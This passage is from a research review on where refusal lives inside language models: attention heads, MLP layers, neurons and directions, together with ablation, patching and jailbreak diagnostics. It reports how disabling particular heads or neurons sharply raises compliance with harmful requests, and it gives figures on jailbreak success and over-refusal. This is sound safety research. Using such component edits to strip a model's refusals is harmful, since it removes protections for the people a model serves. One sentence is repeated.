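Liu and colleagues also compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training. Unlike Chen and colleagues' models, this one was trained for chat by its own developers. All the weight changes above the researchers' threshold were in the attention layers. None of the 50 neurons picked by perturbation probing changed by more than the threshold, yet the logit gap on harmful prompts grew from about 4 to about 16.

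Their explanation is that the neurons already existed and training strengthened the signal they receive from the attention layers. Many small changes in the MLP layers could still fall below the threshold and add up, and the result comes from a single model. But it shows how a neuron can become much more important for refusal while its own weights stay almost the same, because its input has changed. In that case, training only the neurons would adjust weights that ordinary safety training had barely changed, while the attention heads that supply their input stayed frozen.

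## From recognising harm to refusing: attention heads and MLP layers

To refuse a harmful request, a network has to recognise that the request is harmful and then use that information to give a high score to words such as "I cannot". It can fail at either step. Only attention moves information between tokens, so attention heads are an obvious candidate for the first step, and the neurons that respond to their output are a candidate for the second. Early work on safety heads did not separate the two steps.

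### One head in Llama 2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head by how much the model's next-token probabilities change without it. They call the score Ships, for Safety Head ImPortant Score. For a harmful query $q$ and a head $h$ it is

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big),$$

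where $p(q;\theta)$ is the full model's distribution over the next token and $\theta \setminus h$ is the model with the head disabled. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Zhou and colleagues reason that a safety-trained model opens nearly all its refusals in the same way, so a large change probably means a move towards compliance. But the score has no sign, and a head whose loss turned the output into gibberish would also rank high.

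A second version of Ships scores a head across a whole set of harmful queries. It compares the top layer's activations with and without a given head, extracts their main patterns with a singular value decomposition, and adds up the angles by which these patterns rotate. The Sahara algorithm (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm) uses this score to build a group of heads one at a time. It tries all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat, keeps the one with the highest score, then tries every other head in combination with it, and repeats this for groups of up to about five heads. This takes about 6 GPU hours because it doesn't require complete replies, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full text for every head.

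The researchers disabled heads either by flattening their attention, so that each head gave equal weight to every token it could attend to, or by scaling their output down to almost nothing. Flattening the top-scoring head raised Llama 2's average compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 64%, although one head holds only 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna, another chat model built on Llama 2, compliance rose from 27% to 55%. One head in layer 2 of Llama 2 stood out on more than one dataset, while most heads made almost no difference. Flattening three heads brought compliance to 72%, but flattening more lowered it again because the model began to write nonsense, which the researchers did not count as compliance.

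Scaling down the output had hardly any effect, and compliance stayed between 5% and 7%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract the harmful feature from the prompt, which a head with flat attention can't do. However, if the model needed that feature from this head, silencing the head should do at least as much damage as flattening its attention. They suggest that other parts of the network compensate for the loss. The flattened head may instead disrupt later layers, because it still adds a vector to the residual stream, now an average over all the tokens. The two methods' top-ten lists also contain mostly different heads, so the tests may not have involved the same ones. In any case, the 64% does not show that the model needs the head's normal output to refuse.

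The 64% figure may also overstate the harm. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if it was long enough, not repetitive, and free of phrases from a list that included "I cannot" and "However", so a useless reply could count as harmful. With Llama 2's official template and a short system prompt, compliance still rose from zero to more than 30%, so the effect did not depend on an unusual prompt format. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) used the refusal direction to rank heads, also found that ablating a small subset undermined refusal, and argued for spreading safety across more heads.

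### A model can recognise harm without refusing

Neither way of disabling a head shows whether the head helps the model recognise harm or produce the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports distinguishing the two, reporting one direction in the residual stream for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the instruction. A LessWrong post with the same title adds that a model may internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it, which would be one route to over-refusal.

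In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and diverge most in the late layers, according to *HARC* (2026). A harmfulness reading can also reflect something as trivial as which token ends the instruction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), this largely determined the readings taken at that token in 71 of 75 training runs.

In *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng applied the distinction between recognising harm and refusing to attention heads. They looked separately for "detection heads", which respond strongly to harmful prompts, and "refusal heads", which contribute to the tendency to refuse. This does not show whether the refusal heads depend on the detection heads.

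### A gate head and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, a paper from April that has since been revised, Frank (2026) tested for such a dependence. The proposed circuit starts with a "gate", an attention head in the middle of the network that responds to sensitive content by triggering a signal towards refusal. Later "amplifier" heads strengthen that signal. On sensitive prompts, the gate in Qwen3-8B attends mainly to the relevant word, while the amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens.

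Frank used 120 pairs of prompts that share a structure, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. Two of the four tests, directional intervention and activation interchange, measure how likely the model is to give the harmless prompt's answer. The measure is $\ell$, the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, which is low when the answer is likely. It is higher after the sensitive prompt, and the circuit should explain part of the gap. The tests work as follows:

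1. Output attribution measures how much each head's own contribution to the residual stream raises the scores of refusal tokens relative to the first token of the ordinary answer.
2. Directional intervention takes a direction that separates sensitive from harmless prompts and subtracts five times the head's component along it, which reverses that component instead of just removing it. If this makes the ordinary answer more likely after the sensitive prompt, the direction matters in that head.
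3. Activation interchange swaps a head's activations between the two prompts.
4. Knockout sets the gate's output to zero and measures whether the later heads contribute less to refusal.

Activation interchange produces the necessity and sufficiency figures. With $s$ for the sensitive prompt, $c$ for the harmless one, and $h \leftarrow c$ for a head $h$ that receives its activations from the harmless run,

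$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\,h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\,h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)},$$

with each difference averaged over the pairs. Suppose $\ell$ is 3.00 after the sensitive prompt and 1.00 after the harmless one, a gap of 2.00. If swapping one head lowers the 3.00 to 2.98, its necessity is 1%. If the opposite swap raises the 1.00 to 1.01, its sufficiency is 0.5%.

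The real figures are about this small:

| Model | Necessity of the gate | Sufficiency of the gate | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Output attribution would have missed the gate in Qwen3-8B. The gate ranked 149th of 1,152 heads on the first 24 pairs and 292nd on all 120, with less than 1% of the total attribution. This is because output attribution measures only how a head's own vector changes the final token scores, while the gate, in layer 17 of 36, mainly changes what later heads add.

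The gate's effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times, and no draw matched the gate's combined necessity and sufficiency. In a test on 20 pairs, knocking out the gate suppressed the later heads by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% for random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the random head with the largest effect. But Frank ran the interchange test on only the ten Qwen heads that did best in the directional test, so one of the others could be a better gate. The amplifier results for Phi-4-mini are also more mixed than the count of 3 out of 5 suggests, since the head that Frank calls its top amplifier contributed *more* to refusal after the gate was knocked out.

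It is also unclear whether the Qwen circuit is a refusal circuit. All the prompt pairs for Qwen concerned Chinese political censorship, and the model answered most of the sensitive questions, sometimes with a slant. An automated count put refusals at 9 of 120, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. The circuit may have more to do with how Qwen handles politically sensitive topics in general.

### Removing the gate leaves refusal almost intact

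The tests on complete replies used harmful requests and Phi-4-mini. The model refused 30 of 30 requests before Frank removed the gate head and 30 of 30 afterwards. Intervening on 26 heads across several layers reduced this to 18 of 30. An automated scorer produced these counts, and people who did not know which intervention had produced each reply then labelled a separate sample:

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, human labels |
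|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| 5 heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| 26 heads across layers | 14 of 33 |
| 10 top heads across layers | 8 of 33 |

Ten well-chosen heads had a larger effect than the mixed group of 26. The experiment didn't test a random group of the same size, so it does not show that these particular heads were responsible. In Gemma-2-2B, changing the heads in all the selected layers only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29, even though the necessity figure for its gate was high.

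In Phi, the gate may be closer to sufficient for refusal than to necessary for it. When Frank disguised 120 harmful requests with a substitution cipher, the model refused none of them. Frank then copied in the gate's activation from the plain version of each request, which restored 58 refusals by an automated count. Heads A and B in the toy model followed the same pattern. The cipher experiment restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even with activations copied in for ten heads, but the automated scorer had found only nine refusals that could be restored.

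Single heads also tend to matter less in larger models. Frank compared four pairs of models from the same generation, using the strongest head in each:

| Models | Largest directional effect (fall in $\ell$) | Necessity of the best interchange candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
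| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

The directional effect shrank in every pair, by a factor of 1.3 in Qwen3 and 57 in Qwen2.5. Necessity rose in Qwen3, so the trend is less clear on that measure. If the trend continues, tuning one head will be a weak way to improve a large model.

The MLP layers also played a large role in Frank's data. In Qwen3-8B, they accounted for about 23% of the direct attribution on varied prompts and 61% on prompts about a single topic. Swapping the activations of the most important MLP layers changed an internal measure of the signal by 5.2 to 8.7 units, compared with about 2 for the gate.

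### Attention exposes harm and MLP layers add the refusal

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, October 2026) compares whole attention and MLP layers in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and its instruct version, which has gone through post-training (the fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining).

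To measure recognition, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's output whether the prompt was harmful. They used 70 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for training and 30 for testing, with closely matched sentence structures. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A high AUC shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Frank found that probes could reach 100% even on arbitrary labels, which is why it matters to test them on new prompts or topics.

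To measure refusal, they convert the residual stream at each layer directly into token scores, as if that layer were the last. As in Liu and colleagues' logit gap, they then compare tokens that suggest refusal with tokens that suggest compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{refusal tokens} \mid x)}{P(\text{compliance tokens} \mid x)}.$$

The refusal writing score is the change in this number when a layer adds its output. For the MLP in layer $l$,

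$$\mathrm{RWS}_l^{\mathrm{MLP}} = \mathrm{RES}\big(x^{(l+1)}\big) - \mathrm{RES}\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the residual stream just before the MLP. Suppose an MLP layer moves RES from −1 to 2 on a harmful prompt and from −4 to −3.5 on a harmless one. Its scores are 3 and 0.5, and the difference, 2.5, is its harm-selective writing. An MLP layer that added 3 on every prompt would have a harm-selective score of zero.

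In all 36 models, probes detected harmfulness more accurately from attention output than from MLP output, averaged over layers. The gap was widest in the early layers. In those layers, adding attention output to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, while adding MLP output made almost no difference. MLP layers contributed more than attention layers to writing refusal into the residual stream in all 18 instruct models, with the largest contributions near the end of the network.

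Post-training did not consistently make harmfulness easier to read, so the base models already had the information. It did increase harm-selective writing by the MLP layers in all 18 pairs, and by attention in 12. To check that the MLP layers had not just become more active in general, Weng and colleagues compared their writing towards refusal words with their writing towards 16 control vocabularies. The ratio rose from 1.1 to 4.2 after post-training.

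Their claim that post-training moves refusal writing to the late layers has weaker support. The share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%, but the base models were given plain prompts and the instruct models were given prompts in a chat template. When both models in each of six pairs were given identical text, total writing still increased from base to instruct in every pair, but the late share increased in two pairs and fell in four.

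The measure is also somewhat biased towards late layers. The matrix that produces token scores is trained to read the final residual stream, so the measure may miss information that earlier layers store in another form. Like Frank's output attribution, it attributes the whole effect to the MLP layer when an earlier attention head causes that layer to push towards refusal.

### Refusal during reasoning

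Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so they can recognise harm well before they refuse. Weng and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at several points during the reasoning. Probes could still detect harmfulness partway through, although less well than at the start and end. MLP refusal writing stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the visible answer. With reasoning turned off, the median at that point was 13.9.

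The score measures whether the *next* token is likely to open a refusal. In the middle of a reasoning passage that is unlikely, even if the model eventually refuses, so the jump does not mean that the decision to refuse is made only at the end. It does show where the opening of a refusal forms. The same jump appeared with three other sets of refusal words.

Attention can work against refusal at this point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal just before the answer. Scaling down only 3% of these heads brought harmful outputs below 10%. The researchers warn that backup components limit what ablation can achieve.

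### Does the attention signal pass through the MLP layers?

Weng and colleagues used patching to test whether the attention stage feeds the MLP stage, which probes and writing scores cannot show. They ran a harmful prompt, took the outputs of the attention layers where harmfulness was easiest to read, and copied them into a run on a matching harmless prompt, which made refusal more likely. They then repeated the patch while holding selected later MLP layers at their outputs from the unpatched harmless run. If the attention signal works through those MLP layers, most of the patch's effect on refusal should disappear.

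Resetting the MLP layers blocked 64% of the attention patch's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B, but only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. The models' replies changed accordingly. Gemma refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts normally, 58 when attention outputs from harmful prompts were patched in, and 16 when the MLP layers were also reset. For Qwen3-8B the counts were 11, 39 and 14. In reasoning mode the attention patch hardly changed any model's replies, so there was little for the reset to block.

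Resetting any later part of the network might undo an earlier change. As a control, the team reset attention instead of MLP outputs in the same later layers of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. This removed at most 19% of the effect and sometimes increased it, which is good evidence that the signal passes through MLP layers. The evidence for which MLP layers carry it is weaker. Resetting a random set of later MLP layers blocked 49% of the effect in Llama, 30% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Gemma, so in Gemma the choice of layers hardly mattered.

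### Using both signals to diagnose failures

If recognition and refusal are separate stages, a harmful reply could come from a failure at either one. Weng and colleagues built a diagnostic tool, Sentinel, to tell these cases apart. Its perception score, P, averages the standardised probe readings from selected attention layers. Its decision score, D, averages the refusal signal that selected MLP layers write. Both scores are available before the model writes its first word.

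P and D are both high for ordinary harmful requests that models refuse and low for ordinary harmless ones. Jailbreaks differed by type in the three models the team plotted. Prompts that disguise a request as an innocent task had the lowest P, fairly low D and the highest attack success rate, which suggests that the models often failed to recognise the harm. Two other kinds, one refined by repeated attempts and one optimised to read naturally, had higher P but still weak D. Prompts with an optimised suffix left D near its normal level and succeeded less often. Harmless requests that models wrongly refused had higher P than those they answered, and usually higher D. Frank mentions concurrent work on the individual heads that jailbreaks suppress.

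The team then used the scores to choose a short reminder for each prompt. The reminder could stress safety, helpfulness, both or neither. They tested the reminders in eight models on prompts that had already caused a jailbreak or an over-refusal, so the error rates without reminders are very high. Llama Guard 3 is a guard model that classifies prompts separately.

| Method | Compliance with jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless prompts that had caused over-refusal |
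|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Same safety reminder for every prompt | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.6% | 92.5% |
| Sentinel, P only | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Sentinel, D only | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Sentinel, P and D | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Sentinel let through slightly more jailbreaks than a fixed safety reminder but cut over-refusal by almost 30 points. On ordinary harmless prompts it caused almost no refusals (0.13%). Using both signals helped, though part of the gain may come from the extra detail, since the full version uses a separate value for each selected layer. When the team reduced P and D to one number each, the average error rate was 39.3% with both and 41.4% with D alone. In a real system most prompts would be neither jailbreaks nor borderline cases, so these figures are better evidence about the two signals than about how well Sentinel would work in practice.

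### Do the studies conflict?

Zhou and colleagues reported that disabling one attention head broke refusal in Llama 2, while Frank found that removing one from Phi-4-mini had little effect. Differences in method explain much of this gap. Frank set the head's output to zero, which is close to scaling it down, and Zhou and colleagues also found almost no effect when they scaled outputs down. They saw the large change only when they flattened the head's attention. The models and the scoring also differed.

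In Frank's account, attention heads strengthen refusal, but Weng and colleagues found that attention adds little to it overall. Both can be true if heads cancel each other out, because adding up a whole layer hides their opposing effects. Frank found two groups of heads whose activity was strongly anti-correlated, one pushing towards refusal and one away from it. In the instruct models that Weng and colleagues studied, the attention layers' negative contributions were on average 1.2 times as large as the positive ones.

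The positions also roughly agree with those in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which independently estimates the layers where refusal builds up in two of the same models.

| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction peaks (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*) | 11 | 16 |
| Gate head (Frank) | not tested | 17 |
| Attention layers used for P (Weng and colleagues) | 11–13 | 18–21 |
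| MLP layers used for D (Weng and colleagues) | 14–18 | 21–23 |
| Main amplifier heads (Frank) | not tested | 22–23 |
| Refusal tokens gain probability (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*) | 11–25 | 16–35 |

The order of the P and D layers is partly a result of the selection rule, which looked for MLP layers after the attention ones. Frank's Qwen prompts were also political. Still, the gate comes just before the layers where Weng and colleagues read harmfulness most easily, and the amplifiers overlap with the layers where refusal writing begins. The layer-2 head in Llama 2 comes much earlier than any of these and may affect how the network processes the prompt's words before it forms anything like a judgement of harm.

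Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar division in Sarvam-30B, a multilingual reasoning model. This mixture-of-experts model replaces the usual MLP with many small networks, only a few of which process each token. Harmfulness could be read from the middle layers, in a direction almost at right angles to the later change that produced a refusal. The last expert layer pushed towards refusal, and the last attention layer pushed against it. Attribution also found a late expert layer and an opposing attention layer in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

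Kompella and Mahajan's interventions suggest that the component that produces the refusal may be a poor choice to strengthen. Doubling the output of Sarvam's last expert layer more than doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) and degraded its replies. Halving the output of the opposing attention layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and raised perplexity by only 9%. Pushing the middle layers along the harmfulness direction at every generated token restored 65% of refusals and made the model refuse 4% of harmless prompts, though they did not measure the effect on perplexity. Editing the individual heads responsible had no effect.

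The studies are harder to reconcile on where safety training makes its changes. Weng and colleagues showed that post-training increases what MLP layers add towards refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger signal from attention to these layers may explain the increase, since all the large weight changes that Liu and colleagues found were in attention. But when Zhou and colleagues replaced only the attention weights of Llama 2's chat model with those of its base version, the model stayed nearly as safe. Safety training seems to have acted mainly outside attention in Llama 2 and largely within it in Qwen2.5, so the right layers to train may differ between models.

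## Whether different methods find the same mechanism

Researchers who say they have located refusal usually argue roughly as follows:

1. A method ranks a model's components by how much they matter for refusal.
2. Changing the top-ranked components changes how often the model refuses, and changing random ones does not.
3. Therefore the top-ranked components are the refusal mechanism.

The first two statements can be true and the third false, because the third also requires that no other set of components would pass the same test. Researchers can't establish this by testing one set, however carefully. They have to run several methods on the same model and compare the components each one selects. Eswar, Seth and colleagues did this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), and found two methods that both make models refuse more but select almost entirely different components.

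### Stable rankings can be wrong

Eswar and colleagues use "neuron" for one row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that compute a single output number in an attention or MLP layer. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.38 million such rows. The team switches a row off by setting its weights to zero and does no further training, so a change in behaviour can only come from the choice of rows.

They compared seven ranking methods, or "selectors". Random assigns each row an arbitrary score. Magnitude uses the average size of a row's weights, Wanda multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs, and MeanActivation uses the average size of the row's output. The other three trace a score at the model's output back to the rows that influenced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides this output score among the components that produced it, layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG)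 moves from a zero baseline to the real input in 16 steps, measures how sensitive the output score is to each row at each step, and adds up the results. Consensus-2 averages the ranks from LRP and IG.

The first test had nothing to do with refusal. Each selector ranked the rows by their importance for ordinary text, and the researchers zeroed the 30% it ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, the model should survive this fairly well. They also repeated the ranking with 8 text samples instead of 128, to see how much it changed. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave these results, starting from a perplexity of 10.6:

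| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | Perplexity without the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| MeanActivation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

Wanda produced almost the same ranking each time, but following that ranking destroyed the model. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the rows it ranked as important did less damage than zeroing those it ranked as dispensable. A selector can be this consistent because it measures something that hardly varies between texts, such as the size of the weights, even if that is unrelated to which rows the model depends on. The overlap of more than 95% between the sets of safety neurons from Chen and colleagues' five training runs therefore shows that their procedure is repeatable, while the evidence that it picks neurons with an effect comes from their patching experiments.

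Zeroing the rows LRP chose gave a perplexity of 830, compared with 762,286 for a random 30% of rows. When Eswar and colleagues kept the number of rows that LRP had chosen in each layer but picked the rows within each layer at random, perplexity fell to 459. LRP had therefore found layers where zeroing rows did less damage, but its choice of rows within them was worse than chance. It did much better at identifying the most important rows. IG passed the same control, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for random rows in the same layers.

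### Finding the rows that hold refusal back

For refusal, the researchers needed a ranking that ignored rows involved in reading any prompt at all. They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject, from a dataset called CAST. For each prompt $x$ they calculated a margin between the scores of tokens that open refusals and tokens that open compliant replies, much like the logit gap in perturbation probing. A selector then gave each row $i$ a relevance $R_i(x)$, which is negative if the row pushes towards compliance. The average push towards compliance over a set of prompts $D$ is

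$$I_i^{D} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[\max(-R_i(x),\,0)\big].$$

The final score compares the row's rank on harmful prompts with its rank on harmless ones, and subtracts a penalty if ordinary text depends on the row:

$$S_i = \mathrm{rank}\big(I_i^{\text{harmful}}\big) - \mathrm{rank}\big(I_i^{\text{harmless}}\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(L_i).$$

Here $L_i$ is the row's importance for ordinary text, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and each rank runs from 0 to 1 within a layer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a row with ranks of 0.90 on harmful prompts, 0.20 on harmless ones and 0.40 on ordinary text scores 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.50. A row that pushes towards compliance on both harmful and harmless prompts, with ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, scores −0.15 and stays in the model.

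The researchers zeroed the top-scoring rows, so they removed parts that oppose refusal on harmful prompts. "Sufficient" here means that removing the rows is enough to increase refusal. A row can pass this test without helping to produce any refusals, so the test doesn't identify the parts that produce them.

They tested four instruction-tuned models on new CAST prompts about hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. Unedited, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 49% of the hate prompts but only 2% of the legal advice prompts. After the rows chosen by LRP, IG or Consensus-2 were zeroed, it refused between 82% and 95% of the hate and crime prompts and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones. Zeroing randomly chosen rows never produced a refusal rate above 38%. Zeroing the rows chosen by MeanActivation made the model less safe, reducing its refusals of hate prompts to 12%.

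These results are somewhat inflated because they are the best from a grid of 36 settings for $\lambda$ and the number of rows, though neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 points. The selectors also looked for rows that affect the opening words of a refusal, and the classifier that counted refusals is sensitive to the same wording. The edit might therefore only have taught the model phrases typical of refusals, like those controlled by the 50 refusal-wording neurons in Qwen3-4B. The edits also raised the refusal rate on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests in 45 categories, but the same classifier scored those replies.

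### Random rows in the same layers

LRP might again have found only the right layers, rather than the right rows within them. To check, the researchers made three random edits for each topic, each zeroing as many rows per layer as the LRP edit, and averaged the results. They did this only for LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The table also includes two measures of the LRP edit's side effects. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the unedited model refused about 30% of them. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the unedited model solved 51% of them.

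| Topic | Rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | Over-refusal after LRP edit | GSM8K after LRP edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 78% | 29% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 88% | 19% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% | 68% | 23% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 62% | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 68% | 0% |

The choice of rows clearly matters for the first three topics. The 54-point gap for hate is a little misleading, because zeroing random rows pushed refusal below its starting point of 49%. LRP's gain over the unedited model was about 33 points.

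Eswar and colleagues report the widest gap on medical prompts, but the medical and legal comparisons are weak evidence. Zeroing a random 10% of a model's rows may leave it unable to write coherent text, and the classifier may not count gibberish as a refusal. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, doing this without matching the layers raised perplexity from 13 to about 7,000.

 In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, zeroing a random 10% of rows, without matching the layers, raised perplexity from 13 to about 7,000.

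The edits have large side effects in every case. Over-refusal looked negligible on the matched CAST prompts but more than doubled on OR-Bench-Hard. In Qwen3-8B, the LRP edit for crime raised refusal of harmful prompts from 36% to 97%, but it also raised refusal of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts from 60% to 100%. Across the three successful selectors, the hate and crime edits lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 22 to 34 points.

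For medical and legal prompts, the LRP edit badly damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 68% to 23%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Few rows distinguished harmful from harmless prompts on these topics, so LRP had to remove many more rows to have an effect. IG needed to remove only 1% of the rows and left perplexity almost unchanged, but refusal reached only 58% on medical prompts and 54% on legal ones, and GSM8K scores still fell to 18% and 6% respectively.

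### Two lists that both work

LRP and IG both raised refusal, yet the top 1% of their rankings overlapped by only 3% to 6% in every model and on every topic. Overlap here is the share of all rows in either list that appear in both, so about 6% to 11% of each list also appears in the other. This is still more than the 0.5% overlap expected by chance. Independently extracted refusal circuits overlap more, at 26%, but most of their parts still differ.

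The rows identified depended more on the method than on the topic. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's rows for hate and for crime overlapped by 44.5%, while LRP's and IG's rows for hate overlapped by 4.9%.

Two methods can both be right and barely agree, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 40 of a model's 10,000 rows push equally towards compliance, and that the model refuses once any 11 of them are switched off. Over two billion different sets of 11 would work, but sets drawn at random from all 10,000 rows would fail because they would rarely include even one of the 40. If two methods each picked 11 of the 40 at random, they would share about three rows on average, or 16% of the 19 distinct rows picked.

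Eswar and colleagues similarly conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" where many small sets of rows are sufficient. They say that they tested neither necessity nor uniqueness. Their evidence is enough to rule out calling either list *the* refusal mechanism, but low overlap doesn't prove that the model contains two independent mechanisms.

Alternatively, the methods may have found different parts of the same pathway. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP favoured late layers and IG favoured early ones, and blocking a pathway near its start or near its end can have the same result. This can't be the whole explanation, since both methods favoured early layers in Qwen3-8B and their selections still overlapped by at most 5%.

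Measuring overlap by rows may also understate how much the methods agree. An MLP neuron in these models multiplies the outputs of two rows, a "gate" row and an "up" row, so zeroing either one silences the neuron. If LRP picks a neuron's gate row and IG picks its up row, both methods have found the same neuron, but their choices are counted as a disagreement. Over three quarters of LRP's top rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B were gate or up rows, so the overlap in neurons could be noticeably higher than the overlap in rows.

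The best method also varied by model. IG achieved higher refusal than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, but on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method was higher in five comparisons. A method that works on one model therefore needs testing again on other models.

### Neurons that take over

A search that tests neurons one at a time can also miss those that have backups. Li and colleagues designed their August study around this problem, using models that accept images and text.

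Their first step narrowed about a million candidates, in their broad sense of "neuron", to around 2,000 per model. They then patched each candidate with its average activation on safe requests and measured the fall in the probability that the reply would open with a refusal. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average fall for neuron $n$ over 250 harmful requests, its score is

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}},$$

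where $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for 300 control neurons, drawn from the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. If the controls lower the probability by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a neuron that lowers it by 1.1 points scores 5. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests, since some of 2,000 useless neurons would pass an ordinary significance threshold by luck.

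The first of the three search rounds, run before the team disabled any neurons, found only 38% to 78% of the final set. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, the first round confirmed 50 neurons and the second 55. In Gemma-4-31B, the second round found 29 and the third 30, so a fourth round might well have found more neurons.

Some of these later neurons may not be backups. Each round tested only a fixed number of the highest-ranked candidates, so the researchers may not have tested these neurons earlier. But Joad and colleagues cite a study by Prakash and colleagues that supports the idea of backups. It found "hydra" features, which contribute to refusal only after researchers suppress earlier features.

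Even the combined sets of neurons were more necessary for refusal in some models than in others. Disabling 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B cut refusals of directly harmful requests from 93% to 6%, but disabling 92 in Qwen3-VL-8B, from the same family, cut them only from 98% to 87%.

### Different neurons for images

Li and colleagues ran the same search on harmful images, each paired with the same neutral request, to see whether the neurons that respond to harmful text also respond to harmful images. They found between 0 and 9 neurons per model, compared with 48 to 130 for text. They found none in Gemma-4-31B, even though it refused over 90% of the image prompts. The neurons they found in other models had little consistent effect on new images.

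Disabling the text neurons had a larger effect, lowering refusal of the neutral request with a harmful image by 20 points on average. Some refusals of images therefore seem to depend on neurons found with text alone. The search could not trace the rest to individual neurons.

The team also looked for directions that separate harmful from safe inputs, and concluded that text safety occupies about 5 of them and visual safety at least 50. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B cast doubt on that contrast. Removing 50 directions lowered refusal of harmful images by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random directions. That difference of 28 is only slightly larger than the difference of 25 from removing a single direction. For text, removing 5 directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, compared with 1 for random directions, so those 5 can hardly account for the model's refusals. The neuron counts are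 better evidence that the model handles harmful text and harmful images differently.

### Several directions, or one with variations

Eswar and colleagues point out that published studies disagree about how many parts refusal needs, with answers including one direction, several independent directions and a single MLP neuron. Some of this disagreement is about what to count.

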